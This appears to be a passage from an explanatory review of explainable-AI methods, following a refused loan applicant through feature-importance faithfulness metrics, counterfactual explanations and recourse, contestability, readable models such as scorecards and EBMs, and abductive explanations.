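Katakam's benchmark uses invented tabular data with 20 inputs, of which only five or six affect the outcome. The table below shows how well each method's ranking of the inputs correlated with the true ranking, and the share of importance it gave to irrelevant inputs.

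| Method | Linear task | Nonlinear task | Task with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71; 7% | 0.52; 24% | 0.53; 40% |
| SHAP | 0.64; 16% | 0.51; 41% | 0.47; 50% |
| LIME | 0.70; 17% | 0.36; 62% | 0.23; 63% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56; 25% | 0.40; 45% | 0.43; 53% |
| Gradient times input | 0.52; 30% | 0.40; 46% | 0.43; 54% |

Katakam's own method, AGOP-IxG, is a filtered version of the gradient method. It did best on both measures here, but no method led on everything. LIME was slightly better at picking out the most important inputs on the linear task, and SHAP was ahead by a thousandth on the nonlinear one. LIME did much worse on the task with interactions, where it gave 63% of the importance to irrelevant inputs. Spreading importance evenly over all 20 inputs would have given them 70%.

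There are two reasons to be careful with these numbers. First, for the two harder tasks, Katakam calculated the true answers by multiplying gradients by inputs, which may favour gradient methods. Second, the answers come from the formula behind the data, not from the trained networks. Those networks matched every training label, including some that were deliberately noisy, so they must have memorised some noise. They may therefore use irrelevant inputs, in which case a faithful explanation should give those inputs some importance.

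Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, show how far the two kinds of truth can differ. Suppose one sensor reading equals the quantity of interest minus some disturbance, and a second sensor measures the disturbance. A model can recover the quantity perfectly by adding the two readings. The disturbance alone doesn't predict the quantity, but the model needs it to correct the first reading, which makes it what statisticians call a suppressor variable. In medicine, age can be a suppressor variable if a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, because the model may use age to adjust for normal differences in blood pressure between ages.

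Haufe and colleagues report that Shapley values, LIME, integrated gradients, counterfactual explanations and several other methods all give importance to suppressors. Deletion tests don't detect this. Removing the second sensor makes the model worse, so a method that highlights it looks faithful.

The explanation is arguably faithful, since the model does add that reading. The mistake is to conclude that the disturbance is related to the outcome. Haufe and colleagues reply that people use explanations to draw exactly this kind of conclusion. A doctor may reject a sound model because the explanation highlights age, or an auditor may conclude that a hiring model discriminates by sex when the model uses sex only to remove its influence from another input. In Besold and Uckelman's terms, the explanation is accurate but supports a false belief about the world.

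### Whether the measures agree

If several measures consistently ranked explanation methods in the same order, their individual flaws might matter less. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison among these studies, found that only some do. It tested 13 explanation methods with 17 metrics on models that read documents, using eight datasets. Several faithfulness metrics agreed strongly, including some that delete inputs and some that correlate scores with changes in output. A version of Infidelity that replaces inputs with noisy values agreed with none of them. It gave nearly identical results for almost every explanation method, so the researchers considered it unsuitable for their setting. They also rejected monotonicity, a pass-or-fail test that almost everything failed.

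Occlusion, which hides parts of the input and records the effect, scored as the most faithful method. The study's design may partly explain this, because most of the metrics also hide parts of the input and used the same replacement values as the explanation methods. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) identifies the similarity between occlusion and one deletion metric as a main cause of disagreement between metrics. It also finds that metrics with similar mechanisms tend to agree, so a researcher who reports only a few similar metrics can make a method look better than it is.

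Faithfulness metrics for the explanations that language models write about themselves may do no better. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), two such metrics disagreed on an average of 48% of four models' explanations for a set of common-sense questions, close to the 50% expected if each metric had judged by coin flip.

One could try to find out which metrics to trust. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) defines a metric's *diagnosticity* as the probability that it ranks the more faithful of two explanations higher:

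$$D(F)=P(u\succ_F v\mid u\succ v)$$

The formula measures how often metric *F* rates explanation *u* as more faithful than *v* when *u* really is more faithful. Using it requires pairs of explanations for which researchers already know which is more faithful. They can get these by pairing serious explanations with random ones, but a metric that passes this easy test may still be unable to choose between SHAP and LIME.

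Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, think that many disagreements between faithfulness metrics aren't measurement errors. They rewrite eight metrics in a common form and find that the metrics test different claims. The form specifies which changes to make, what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results.

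*Comprehensiveness* is how much the model's support for its decision drops when a tester removes the inputs an explanation names, and *sufficiency* is how much it drops when the tester keeps only those inputs. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who is bankrupt or unemployed, and an applicant is both. An explanation that names only bankruptcy does perfectly on sufficiency, because bankruptcy alone leads to refusal, but fails on comprehensiveness, because the applicant would still be refused for being unemployed. The applicant can correctly conclude from this explanation that bankruptcy was enough for a refusal, but not that they would have got the loan without it.

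### One definition of correctness or many

Haufe and colleagues blame the confusion on researchers who design an algorithm first and look for uses afterwards. They note that LIME's inventors never defined which inputs it should highlight, so in effect the correct answer is whatever LIME highlights. They want researchers to find out what users need to know, state it as a formal problem, and only then design a method. Researchers would next use proofs and benchmarks with known answers to check whether the method solves the problem, and leave refinements such as stability until last.

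One proposed formal condition is that a method should give importance only to inputs statistically associated with the outcome. Suppressors would then get no importance, which would help a scientist looking for causes of a disease. But the condition would be a bad rule for a developer who wants to know which inputs she can safely delete, because deleting the second sensor would ruin the model.

Leue and colleagues would require, by definition, that an explanation consist of "provably correct" information. But one can only prove a definite statement, and a bar chart with −15 beside "debt" isn't one until somebody specifies what the number means.

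Shanklin and colleagues also argue that the general requirement of faithfulness doesn't specify what an explanation claims, and that this has to be determined by how the explanation is used. They test this on American credit refusal notices, using a procedure from researchers at Wells Fargo that names the factors with the largest Shapley values.

They imagine an applicant whose short credit history and heavy use of her credit limit together add 4 points to her risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Overdue debts add 3 points and recent credit checks add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 points equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice with room for two reasons names the overdue debts and the credit checks. Yet correcting either her credit history or her credit use would lower her score by 4 points, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the lender had the wrong figure for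 her credit use, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by their individual effects doesn't always work. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one changes nothing, so the notice might mention neither. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of these notices justifies comparing an applicant with someone who barely qualified, but that it doesn't settle how to treat combined effects.

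Speith and Langer suspect there may never be a gold standard for evaluation, because the best method depends on the context. Haufe and colleagues also expect different definitions for different uses, so the two camps disagree less than the call for formalization suggests. Both positions imply that a lender should state what its explanation means before it reports a faithfulness score. That is harder for "debt: −15", which could mean several things, than for the sentence about a debt of €20,000.

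## Counterfactual explanations: changing or contesting a decision

The applicant can use a counterfactual explanation such as "With a debt of €20,000, you would have got the loan" in two ways. If she accepts the refusal, she can pay off €5,000 and apply again. Changing one's circumstances to get a better decision is called recourse. If she thinks the refusal was a mistake, she needs contestability, the ability to show that a decision was wrong and have it reversed. Counterfactual explanations are much better suited to recourse, although their advice can still fail.

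### Finding the nearest approval

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, treated the search for a counterfactual as an optimisation problem. For a case *x* and a desired output *y′*, a computer looks for the closest input *x′* that produces that output:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

Here *f* is the model and *d* measures the distance between the two inputs. The computer solves the problem repeatedly, increasing *λ* until the output is close enough to the target. It also starts from several random points, because a single search can get stuck on a poor solution.

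The refused applicant has a score of −5 and needs 10. These are some of the changes she might consider:

| Change | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Debt from 25 to 20 | 10 | Approval |
| Income from 30 to 45 | 10 | Approval |
| Missed payment removed | 5 | Refusal |
| Missed payment removed and income from 30 to 35 | 10 | Approval |

If she relied on the formula's slope, she would overestimate how much debt she must pay off. At a debt of €25,000, each €1,000 she pays off adds one point, so she would conclude that she must pay off €15,000. Paying off €5,000 is enough because it brings her debt down to the threshold at €20,000, which the slope doesn't reflect.

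Which approval is nearest depends on how one measures distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the input's median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of how much it varies between people, and adding up the results:

$$d(x,x')=\sum_k\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

If the MAD is 10 for both income and debt, the debt cut has a distance of 0.5 and the raise a distance of 1.5. If the MAD for debt is 2 instead, the debt cut has a distance of 2.5, and the raise becomes the nearest change that leads to approval. The distance can't be calculated if most applicants have no missed payments, because that input's MAD is then zero and the formula divides by it. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026) uses the standard deviation in such cases.

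Wachter and colleagues tested several distances on a neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. With an ordinary squared distance, the search produced students whose race was 0.3 or −0.4, although the data used only 0 for white and 1 for black. They then restricted race to those two values and used the distance above. In their examples, only the exam score changed for the three white students. For the two black students, both the exam score and race changed, with race switching to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race.

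### What good advice requires

The nearest input may describe an impossible person. The same mathematics produces adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that people barely notice but a network mislabels them. Even a realistic counterfactual may be useless as advice, and *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) notes that good recourse needs further properties. The main ones are:

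- **Plausibility:** the counterfactual resembles real cases. A common measure is its average distance from the nearest cases in the training data.
- **Actionability:** the person can make the change. Researchers usually enforce this by fixing inputs such as age.
- **Diversity:** the person gets several different options. One measure is the average distance between them.
- **Stability:** the advice survives small changes, above all changes to the model. The usual measure is the share of counterfactuals that still work afterwards.

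Removing a missed payment isn't actionable, for example, because the applicant can't change the past. Researchers don't always apply this rule carefully. *RecourseBench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) treats criminal history as changeable in a dataset about reoffending.

Ahmed and colleagues compared 27 methods and found that none was best overall. On the reoffending data, ROAR, which aims for stability, changed all seven inputs, while Wachter's method changed one. But with neural networks, Wachter's method found a working counterfactual for only 74% of cases on that dataset and 70% on a credit dataset.

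Greater diversity also meant larger changes for the applicant. On German credit data, the options from DiCE were about four times as far apart as those from a rival method, but almost five times as far from the applicant's current situation. An applicant may prefer two similar, achievable options to five varied ones that require too much change.

### When the lender updates its model

Suppose the applicant spends a year paying off €5,000, and meanwhile the lender raises the required score to 12. Her score is now 10, so the lender refuses her again even though she did exactly what it suggested in its letter.

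Kostrzewa and Zięba measured how often this might happen. They trained five neural networks on each of four datasets, then made 200 changed versions of each network, for example by retraining it on different data, starting from new random weights or altering its architecture. The table shows the average share of counterfactuals that still worked on the changed versions, for the datasets on home-equity loans and breast tumours. The size of a change is the average change per input, in the units described above.

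| Method | Still valid, loans | Size of change, loans | Still valid, tumours | Size of change, tumours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | 52.1% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 1.16 |
| APΔS | 94.7% | 0.36 | 58.5% | 0.69 |
| RNCE | 99.2% | 0.95 | 98.5% | 1.57 |
| RobX (strict setting) | 100.0% | 1.37 | 100.0% | 2.62 |

Nearly half of the counterfactuals that Wachter's method produced for loans failed after retraining, although even the most disruptive kind of retraining changed only about 5% of predictions on average across the datasets. They failed because the nearest counterfactual is usually only just enough to change the decision, so a small shift in the model can undo it. RobX avoids this by producing counterfactuals that require a larger change, about three times as large for loans.

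Greater stability doesn't always require larger changes from the applicant. On the loan data, APΔS's counterfactuals were far more stable than those from Wachter's method and asked for slightly smaller changes. But APΔS's guarantee covers only small changes to a network's parameters. On the tumour data, 94% of its counterfactuals still worked after such changes, but only 11% did after the network was retrained from new random weights. Ahmed and colleagues found similar variation among seven methods designed for stability. When they tested the methods' advice for German borrowers on a neural network trained on a second dataset, between 34% and 100% of it still worked, depending on the method. The method that scored 100% had found no working counterfactuals for a neural network on the reoffending data.

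The lender may also already have several equally accurate models to choose from. *ElliCE* (2026) proposes searching for counterfactuals that work across many models with an almost equally good fit to the data. This protects the applicant if the lender switches between those models, but not if it tightens its standards. The lender could instead promise to honour its letter for a year, so that it bears the cost of an update. For a specific statement like the one about €20,000, that seems fairer than asking the applicant to pay off more debt just in case.

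### When one change causes another

Wachter and colleagues treat inputs as independent and don't model how one affects another. They argue that building and explaining an accurate causal model would be extremely hard, and that counterfactuals are useful without one, for instance in checking data for errors.

The omission matters more for recourse. Suppose the applicant pays off €5,000 by selling the car she drives to work, then has to take a job that pays €3,000 less. Her new score is 27 − 20 = 7, still a refusal. Connections between inputs can also help her. If she gets a €5,000 raise and puts all of it towards her debt, her income is 35, her debt is 20 and her score is 15, so she doesn't need the €15,000 raise in the table.

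*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes a proposal by Karimi and colleagues to recommend actions instead of new input values. A causal model predicts the further effects of each action, and a computer looks for the action that leads to approval with the least effort from the applicant. But the lender needs a causal model of its applicants' lives, and that model can be wrong.

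### A better score without a lower risk

The applicant could also borrow €5,000 from her sister and use it to pay the bank. If the loan from her sister isn't on record, her score rises to 10 and the lender approves. She still owes €25,000, so she is no more likely to repay.

König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, distinguish advice that changes the decision from advice that changes the person's actual qualification. Both kinds look for the action *a* with the lowest cost, but under different conditions:

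$$P(\hat L=1\mid x,\mathrm{do}(a))\ge t\qquad\text{or}\qquad P(L=1\mid x,\mathrm{do}(a))\ge t$$

Here *L̂* is the model's decision, *L* is whether the person is really qualified, and *t* is the required probability of success. Karimi's causal recourse uses the condition on the left, and the condition on the right defines improvement-focused recourse.

Advice that improves a person's score, but not the quality the score is meant to predict, can stop working when the model is updated. König and colleagues imagine an employer whose model favours software engineers who are active on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. If the employer advises rejected applicants to be more active, the applicants can use a tool that posts trivial changes every day. Activity then no longer indicates skill, so the next model stops favouring it and rejects them again.

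In experiments with invented data and one college admissions dataset, König and colleagues retrained the model after rejected applicants had followed its advice. In the college setting, the acceptance rate of these applicants fell by nearly 80% with counterfactual explanations and with causal recourse, but didn't change with improvement-focused recourse. The researchers deliberately made it easier to change the score than to improve, so the 80% drop doesn't estimate what would happen at a real college.

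Even advice to become better qualified can backfire. In another of their examples, the model rejects people who have neither a degree nor much GitHub activity, and these people tend to be less able to work independently. Only about 18% of those who then get a degree are qualified, compared with 55% of the other applicants who have both a degree and GitHub activity. If the rejected applicants who got degrees make up a fifth of the new training data, the retrained model rejects everyone with that profile.

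### Showing that a refusal was wrong

Recourse takes the refusal as correct. An applicant who disputes it needs to know what would make it incorrect, and Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, define two standards. They write the ideal decision, the decision that the evidence supports and the actual decision as:

$$d^*=y\qquad d=\mathbf 1[p(x)>\tau]\qquad \hat d=\mathbf 1[\hat p(\tilde x)>\tau]$$

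For a loan, *y* is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if she wouldn't. The true probability that someone with her data, *x*, would repay is *p(x)*, and *τ* is the minimum probability the lender accepts. The lender actually decides using *p̂*, the model's estimate of *p*, and *x̃*, the data on record, which may contain errors.

The refusal is *normatively contestable* if the applicant would have repaid. It is *epistemically contestable* if her true data make repayment likely enough to meet the lender's own standard. A refusal can be normatively contestable without being epistemically contestable, because some people who are unlikely to repay do so.

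Explanations seem to help when they conflict with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on German credit data and found an applicant who had asked for 1,344 and been unsuccessful, but would have succeeded by asking for 1,382. It seems absurd that asking for more should help. Yet the counterfactual doesn't show which of the two decisions is wrong, and perhaps the tree should have refused both requests. (They chose the most extreme case from a poor model. It was right 68% of the time, while approving everyone would have been right about 70% of the time.)

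They prove the general point with a simple model. Suppose each person has a value between 0 and 1 that equals her true probability of repaying, and the lender requires a probability above 50%. The model's estimate rises from 0 to 100% as the value goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 0 as the value goes from 0.5 to 1, so the model approves people with values between 0.25 and 0.75.

- **Counterfactual:** the model refuses someone at 0.20 but would approve her at 0.26. Such similar people should get the same decision, but the mistake is the approval at 0.26.
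- **LIME:** at 0.60, the explanation shows the estimate falling when it should rise. The estimates are wrong, but the model still correctly approves everyone nearby.
- **Anchors:** the rule is that the model approves everyone between 0.25 and 0.75. This is wrong for someone at 0.49 but right for someone at 0.55.

In each case, the explanation shows that the model makes an error on inputs close to the person's, but the decision about her is correct. Most models make some errors, so finding such an error isn't enough to reverse a decision.

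### Evidence that could reverse it

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a decision. One is that equally good models disagree about the applicant. Suppose the lender's training procedure could have produced 100 equally good models, of which 70 would refuse her and 30 would approve her. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a model picked at random from such a set has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her.

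That is a good reason to review her case, but it doesn't mean that her refusal has a 30% chance of being wrong. If refusal is correct, the 30 models that approve her are wrong. The result therefore describes how reliable the procedure is for her, and the lender would need more evidence to decide which group of models is right.

Correcting an error in the applicant's data may or may not change the decision. If the lender recorded a missed payment that never happened, her correct score is 5 and the refusal stands. If her true debt is 20, her correct score is 10 and the lender should approve the loan. Sometimes the decision changes only when several errors are corrected together. Correcting her income from 30 to 35 raises the score to 0, which isn't enough, but also removing the false missed payment raises it to 10, which is.

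To find such errors, she needs to see the data on record and test corrected values on the model. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend giving people this "what-if" access for a limited number of inputs. The argument assumes that the model is sound, but a lender that relies on the model can hardly dispute that assumption.

The remaining kind of evidence is a relevant fact that the model ignored, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a theorem that using more information in ideal predictions does not increase the number of wrong decisions on average. As stated, the theorem holds only if the lender's threshold is 50%.

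Suppose the lender requires a 90% chance of repayment and approves a group whose members each have a 91% chance. New facts divide the group into halves with chances of 89% and 93%. The lender now refuses the first half, most of whom would have repaid, and its share of wrong decisions rises from 9% to 48%. The theorem holds if we count a default as nine times as bad as a mistaken refusal, which is what a 90% threshold implies. More information then helps the lender on average, but it may still lead to more mistaken refusals.

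The lender usually has no model that includes the new fact, so the applicant has to argue that the fact matters enough to change the decision. In practice, this means negotiating with someone who has the authority to change it.

### Grounds for a second look

Huang and Grote set a lower standard for contestability. They require only enough information to start a review, not enough to overturn a decision. A nearby error might sometimes meet that standard, so the two papers disagree less than they seem to.

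Huang and Grote also consider discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave out. An applicant who is told "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" doesn't have to guess which of two similar cases the model got wrong. If everything else stayed the same, the problem is the model's reliance on race. They think this may be sufficient grounds to demand that the employer revoke its decision.

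However, the applicant may never receive that sentence. A company could instead send her a harmless counterfactual about work experience, which might be equally true. As Wachter and colleagues point out, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant. The decision may also depend on a combination of characteristics. She might have got an interview if she were a white man, but not if only her race or only her sex were different. With five yes-or-no characteristics, there are 31 combinations of changes to check.

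Counterfactuals are also an inefficient way to find data errors. Huang and Grote describe a mortgage applicant whose recorded debt-to-income ratio is wrong. She will notice the error only if the bank happens to send her a counterfactual about that ratio, so it would be easier for the bank to ask her to confirm her data.

They propose letting people put a limited number of their own questions to the model, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the system. This is close to the what-if access that Freiesleben and colleagues recommend. The limit is necessary because unlimited questions could reveal private data or let someone copy the model. It also makes the case worker more important, since applicants with only a few questions need to choose them carefully.

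Both papers suggest that one counterfactual chosen by the lender is a weak basis for contesting a decision, even though the EU court suggested that such information might be enough.

### Verdict on the four criteria

Counterfactual explanations can communicate effectively to an applicant who wants a loan next time, because they give her a specific target, which a chart of importance scores doesn't. But the target has to involve things she can change, and it has to remain valid long enough for her to reach it. To contest a refusal, she also needs to see her data and be able to ask her own questions.

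The greatest strength of counterfactual explanations is sufficient accuracy, because a lender can check each one on the current model. This check doesn't show that the change is the smallest possible, which depends on how distance is measured, or that it would still work on next year's model.

A counterfactual can describe the lender's formula accurately without being sufficiently true about the applicant. The formula would have approved the applicant with a debt of 20, but her recorded debt may be wrong, and moving €5,000 of it to her sister may not make her a safer borrower. Improvement-focused recourse addresses the second problem if the lender knows enough about what causes people to repay.

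These studies didn't test epistemic satisfaction. A definite answer such as "€20,000" could easily satisfy an applicant who only wants to know what to do next. If the lender's record of her debt is wrong, that answer could also lead her to stop asking questions too early and start saving instead of checking the record.

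## Readable models and rules with guarantees

Counterfactuals and importance scores both describe a model that the recipient can't read. A lender doesn't need them if it uses a readable model, such as the loan formula. Anyone can use that formula to calculate the refused applicant's score: 30 − 25 − 10 = −5.

Even this formula is hard to summarise in one line. "A missed payment lowers the score by 10 points" is false for anyone with a debt of €20,000 or less. "Another €1,000 of debt lowers the score by one point" is false for an applicant with one missed payment whose debt rises from €20,000 to €21,000, because she loses 11 points. Both sentences are false because a single condition links the two inputs, and real models often have many such conditions.

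### Scorecards, trees and curves

A scorecard adds up points for a few facts and converts the total into a risk. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows one that predicts whether police will arrest a released prisoner again within three years. It has five items, each worth one point or minus one. A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither for breaking a local ordinance, gets one point for his age and one for the arrests, so his total is two and his risk is 73.1%. At 45 he would get minus one for his age instead, so his total would be zero and his risk 26.9%.

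A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, and a reader needs only the ones on the path to her own case. Rudin points out that older algorithms, which pick one question at a time, may use 200 conditions where 5 would predict equally well. Newer ones look for the tree or list of rules *f* that minimises

$$\text{share of training cases misclassified}+\lambda\times\text{size}(f)$$

With *λ* = 0.01, an extra condition has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be worth adding. This search is slow. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce sparse models took significantly longer to train.

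Small trees don't suit every problem. Each question in a tree compares one input with a fixed number, so a tree can't directly check whether income exceeds debt by 10. It would need a separate branch for every €1,000 of debt to imitate that subtraction.

A reader can see each input's contribution to an additive model as a curve. The best-known additive model is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which came from Microsoft Research, according to *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025). The debt curve shows a loan officer how much a debt of 25 adds or subtracts. But separate curves can't reproduce the loan formula, because they would have to subtract the same amount for a missed payment at any debt, while the formula subtracts 0 at a debt of 15 and 10 at a debt of 25. EBMs can include terms for pairs of inputs, which a reader sees as a coloured grid. A reader can understand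 one grid, but 30 inputs form 435 pairs, and Rudin cites the psychological finding that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two.

### Concept bottlenecks and hidden information

All these models need inputs that mean something to people, and a single pixel doesn't. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes a two-stage alternative called a concept bottleneck model. A neural network first estimates named concepts from an image, such as whether a bird has black wings, and a second model predicts the species from those estimates alone. A birdwatcher can read the estimates and correct a wrong one. The first stage usually remains opaque, so she can't see how the network recognised the wings.

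The estimates often contain information that their names don't suggest, which researchers call leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model whose estimate for "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team, because the team helps to predict that the person is male. An estimate such as 0.83 can encode this extra information in its decimals. Correcting "young" to zero may then also remove the information about the team, so the prediction could change for a reason unrelated to age. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) also reports that leakage makes these models harder to interpret and correct.

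Leakage doesn't directly reduce accuracy, so developers can easily miss it. One test is to predict the answer using only concepts that are known to be irrelevant. If the predictions are accurate, those concepts must contain hidden information.

Restricting each concept to a yes-or-no value reduces leakage, but *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that some remains. Other designs deliberately let information from the image bypass the concepts. According to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), removing that bypass can make predictions substantially worse.

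A low leakage score can also mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tested four designs with a leakage measure that is zero when concepts carry no extra information about the answer. The standard design scored 0.052, and the highest score was 0.108. The lowest was 0.002, but only because that design predicted the answer from the image and not from its concepts.

### Rudin's case against black boxes

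Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should use a black box if a readable model performs equally well. Her main example is COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, which uses more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks mistype 1% of these entries, more than half of all forms contain an error.

On data from one Florida county, a list of three rules was about as accurate as COMPAS, a secret model used to predict reoffending. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. However, Rudin notes that COMPAS would apparently be readable if its makers published it, so the example supports disclosing models at least as much as simplifying them.

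Readable models also let people see which factors they leave out. COMPAS does not include the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin thinks many judges may not know this. A loan officer who has the loan formula can see that it leaves out guarantors, so she knows to consider a guarantor herself.

Rudin also gives a reason to expect accurate readable models in many fields. Many models often fit limited data almost equally well, which is also why equally good models can give different results for the same applicant. If the set of good models is large and varied, it probably includes a simple one. She presents this as a plausible theory and doesn't claim that it holds for every dataset.

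### What readable models cost in accuracy

Besold and Uckelman, by contrast, thought that choosing a readable method often reduced performance significantly, possibly so much that the system could no longer do its job.

For tables of data, such as loan applications, recent results partly support each side. TabArena is a benchmark of 51 such datasets, and *TabAbax* (2026) reports the benchmark's rankings from November 2026. *TabPFN-3* (2026) explains the two measures in the table below. Elo reflects how often one method beats another, and a 400-point lead means winning about 91% of the time. The last column shows how much lower, on average, the best method's error was on each dataset.

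| Model | Directly readable? | Elo | Best method's error was lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | No | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees), tuned | No | 1,368 | 17.7% |
| EBM, tuned | Yes | 1,220 | 21.2% |
| Random forest, tuned | No | 1,138 | 23.4% |
| Linear model, tuned | Yes | 949 | 34.6% |

LightGBM, a boosted-tree model, would beat the EBM about 70% of the time, but usually by a small margin, and the EBM did better than the random forest. This fits with *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024), which compared seven additive models with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability.

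The gap between the EBM and the best models is much larger. Kumo-Tabular would beat it almost 99% of the time. Most of the leaders are now tabular foundation models, networks that learn from many tables in advance and then make predictions for a new one. LightGBM ranked third when *TabArena* (2025) introduced the benchmark, but by November 2026 its best version was 25th of 99 entries. In a slightly later ranking in *Seldon TFM family* (2026), another opaque model, LimiX-2-1016, had passed Kumo-Tabular.

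Rudin's claim that complex models often have no significant advantage on tabular data was therefore much easier to defend in 2018 than it is now. The gap is an average, though, and may be negligible on a particular lender's data. Rudin cites a 2018 contest by the credit-scoring company FICO, which asked entrants to build a black box and explain it. Readable models did as well as the black boxes, and an additive model by Rudin's own team won a prize.

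A lender also has to choose among readable models. Billa and colleagues found that EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, usually performed best at predicting numbers. No method was consistently best at predicting yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether someone will repay, so the lender needs to try several.

Benchmarks also don't measure how readability helps people find errors in their data. When Rudin's team predicted failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results helped the team find and correct problems in the data, which improved predictions significantly.

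For images and text, Besold and Uckelman's claim still largely holds. No scorecard handles text nearly as well as a large language model. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in image recognition, but describes networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of it with parts of training images. These networks were about as accurate as the ones they were built from. A reader can see that the bird's head resembles a known sparrow's head, but may have to guess in what respect.

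### Rules extracted from a black box

A lender that keeps a black box can imitate it with a readable surrogate, often a small decision tree. Suppose the loan formula were secret and the surrogate simply refused anyone with a debt above 20. The surrogate would match the formula for the refused applicant, but it would also refuse someone with an income of 60, a debt of 30 and no missed payments, who scores 30 under the formula and gets the loan.

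Rudin argues that if a surrogate is wrong 10% of the time, people can trust neither it nor the black box. A lender can reduce this problem by comparing the two models' outputs for each applicant, but the surrogate may still reach the same output from different inputs. For example, the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS's scores, then accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, since race is correlated with age and criminal history.

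Anchors, by the inventors of LIME, looks for conditions *A* that the case *x* meets and under which the black box *f* nearly always gives the same output:

$$P\bigl(f(z)=f(x)\mid z\text{ meets }A\bigr)\ge\tau$$

Here *z* is a randomly altered version of the case, and *τ* might be 95%. Among the rules that pass, Anchors favors one that covers many cases. For the refused applicant, it might find the rule "income at most 32 and debt above 20". This rule has a few exceptions, such as an income of 32 and a debt of 21 with no missed payments, which scores 11. Whether the rule passes depends on how often such cases appear in the sample.

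### Rules without exceptions

An abductive explanation allows no exceptions: its inputs guarantee the output whatever values the others take, and it includes no input that the guarantee doesn't need. For a set *X* of inputs and a domain *D* of possible cases, the guarantee is:

$$\forall x'\in D:\;\bigl(x'_i=x_i\text{ for all }i\in X\bigr)\Rightarrow f(x')=f(x)$$

The domain is part of the claim, so *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) gives every input a lower and an upper limit in its definition. For the loan, let income and debt each range from 0 to 200 and missed payments from 0 to 12. The usual procedure starts with all the inputs fixed and tries to free them one at a time:

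| Inputs fixed at the applicant's values | Most favourable value of the other input | Score | Refusal guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 30, debt 25 | No missed payments | 5 | Yes |
| Debt 25, one missed payment | Income 200 | 165 | No |
| Income 30, one missed payment | Debt 0 | 30 | No |

The abductive explanation can omit the missed payment but must include both income and debt, so it is "income 30 and debt 25". From it, the applicant can learn that disputing the missed payment alone won't get her the loan, but not what would.

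The answer can change with the range of incomes considered. If the lender offered this loan only to people with incomes up to 34, a debt of 25 would guarantee refusal by itself, because the highest possible score would be 9. A refusal can also have several abductive explanations, for example if bankruptcy and unemployment would each have been enough to guarantee it.

Létoffé and colleagues, who base their criticism of SHAP on these explanations, report that fast algorithms exist for computing them in several families of models. For random forests and neural networks, computing them is hard. According to *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025), each check on a neural network is NP-complete, meaning that no known algorithm is fast in every case. The paper's solution is to check a smaller, simplified network first and add detail only when necessary.

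Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, give recent figures for image networks:

| Network | Pixels in the image | Average pixels in the explanation | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 10 neurons, handwritten digits | 784 | 224 | 14 seconds |
| Small convolutional network, handwritten digits | 784 | 114 | 34 seconds |
| ResNet-2B, photographs | 1,024 | 548, possibly more than necessary | 32 minutes |

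These networks are tiny by current standards. The first has about 8,000 adjustable numbers and ResNet-2B has somewhat more than 100,000, while large language models have billions. Exact methods ran out of time or memory on ResNet-2B, so Boumazouza and colleagues used an approximation. Its guarantee is sound, but the explanation may include unnecessary pixels. Another version of the procedure left 783 pixels.

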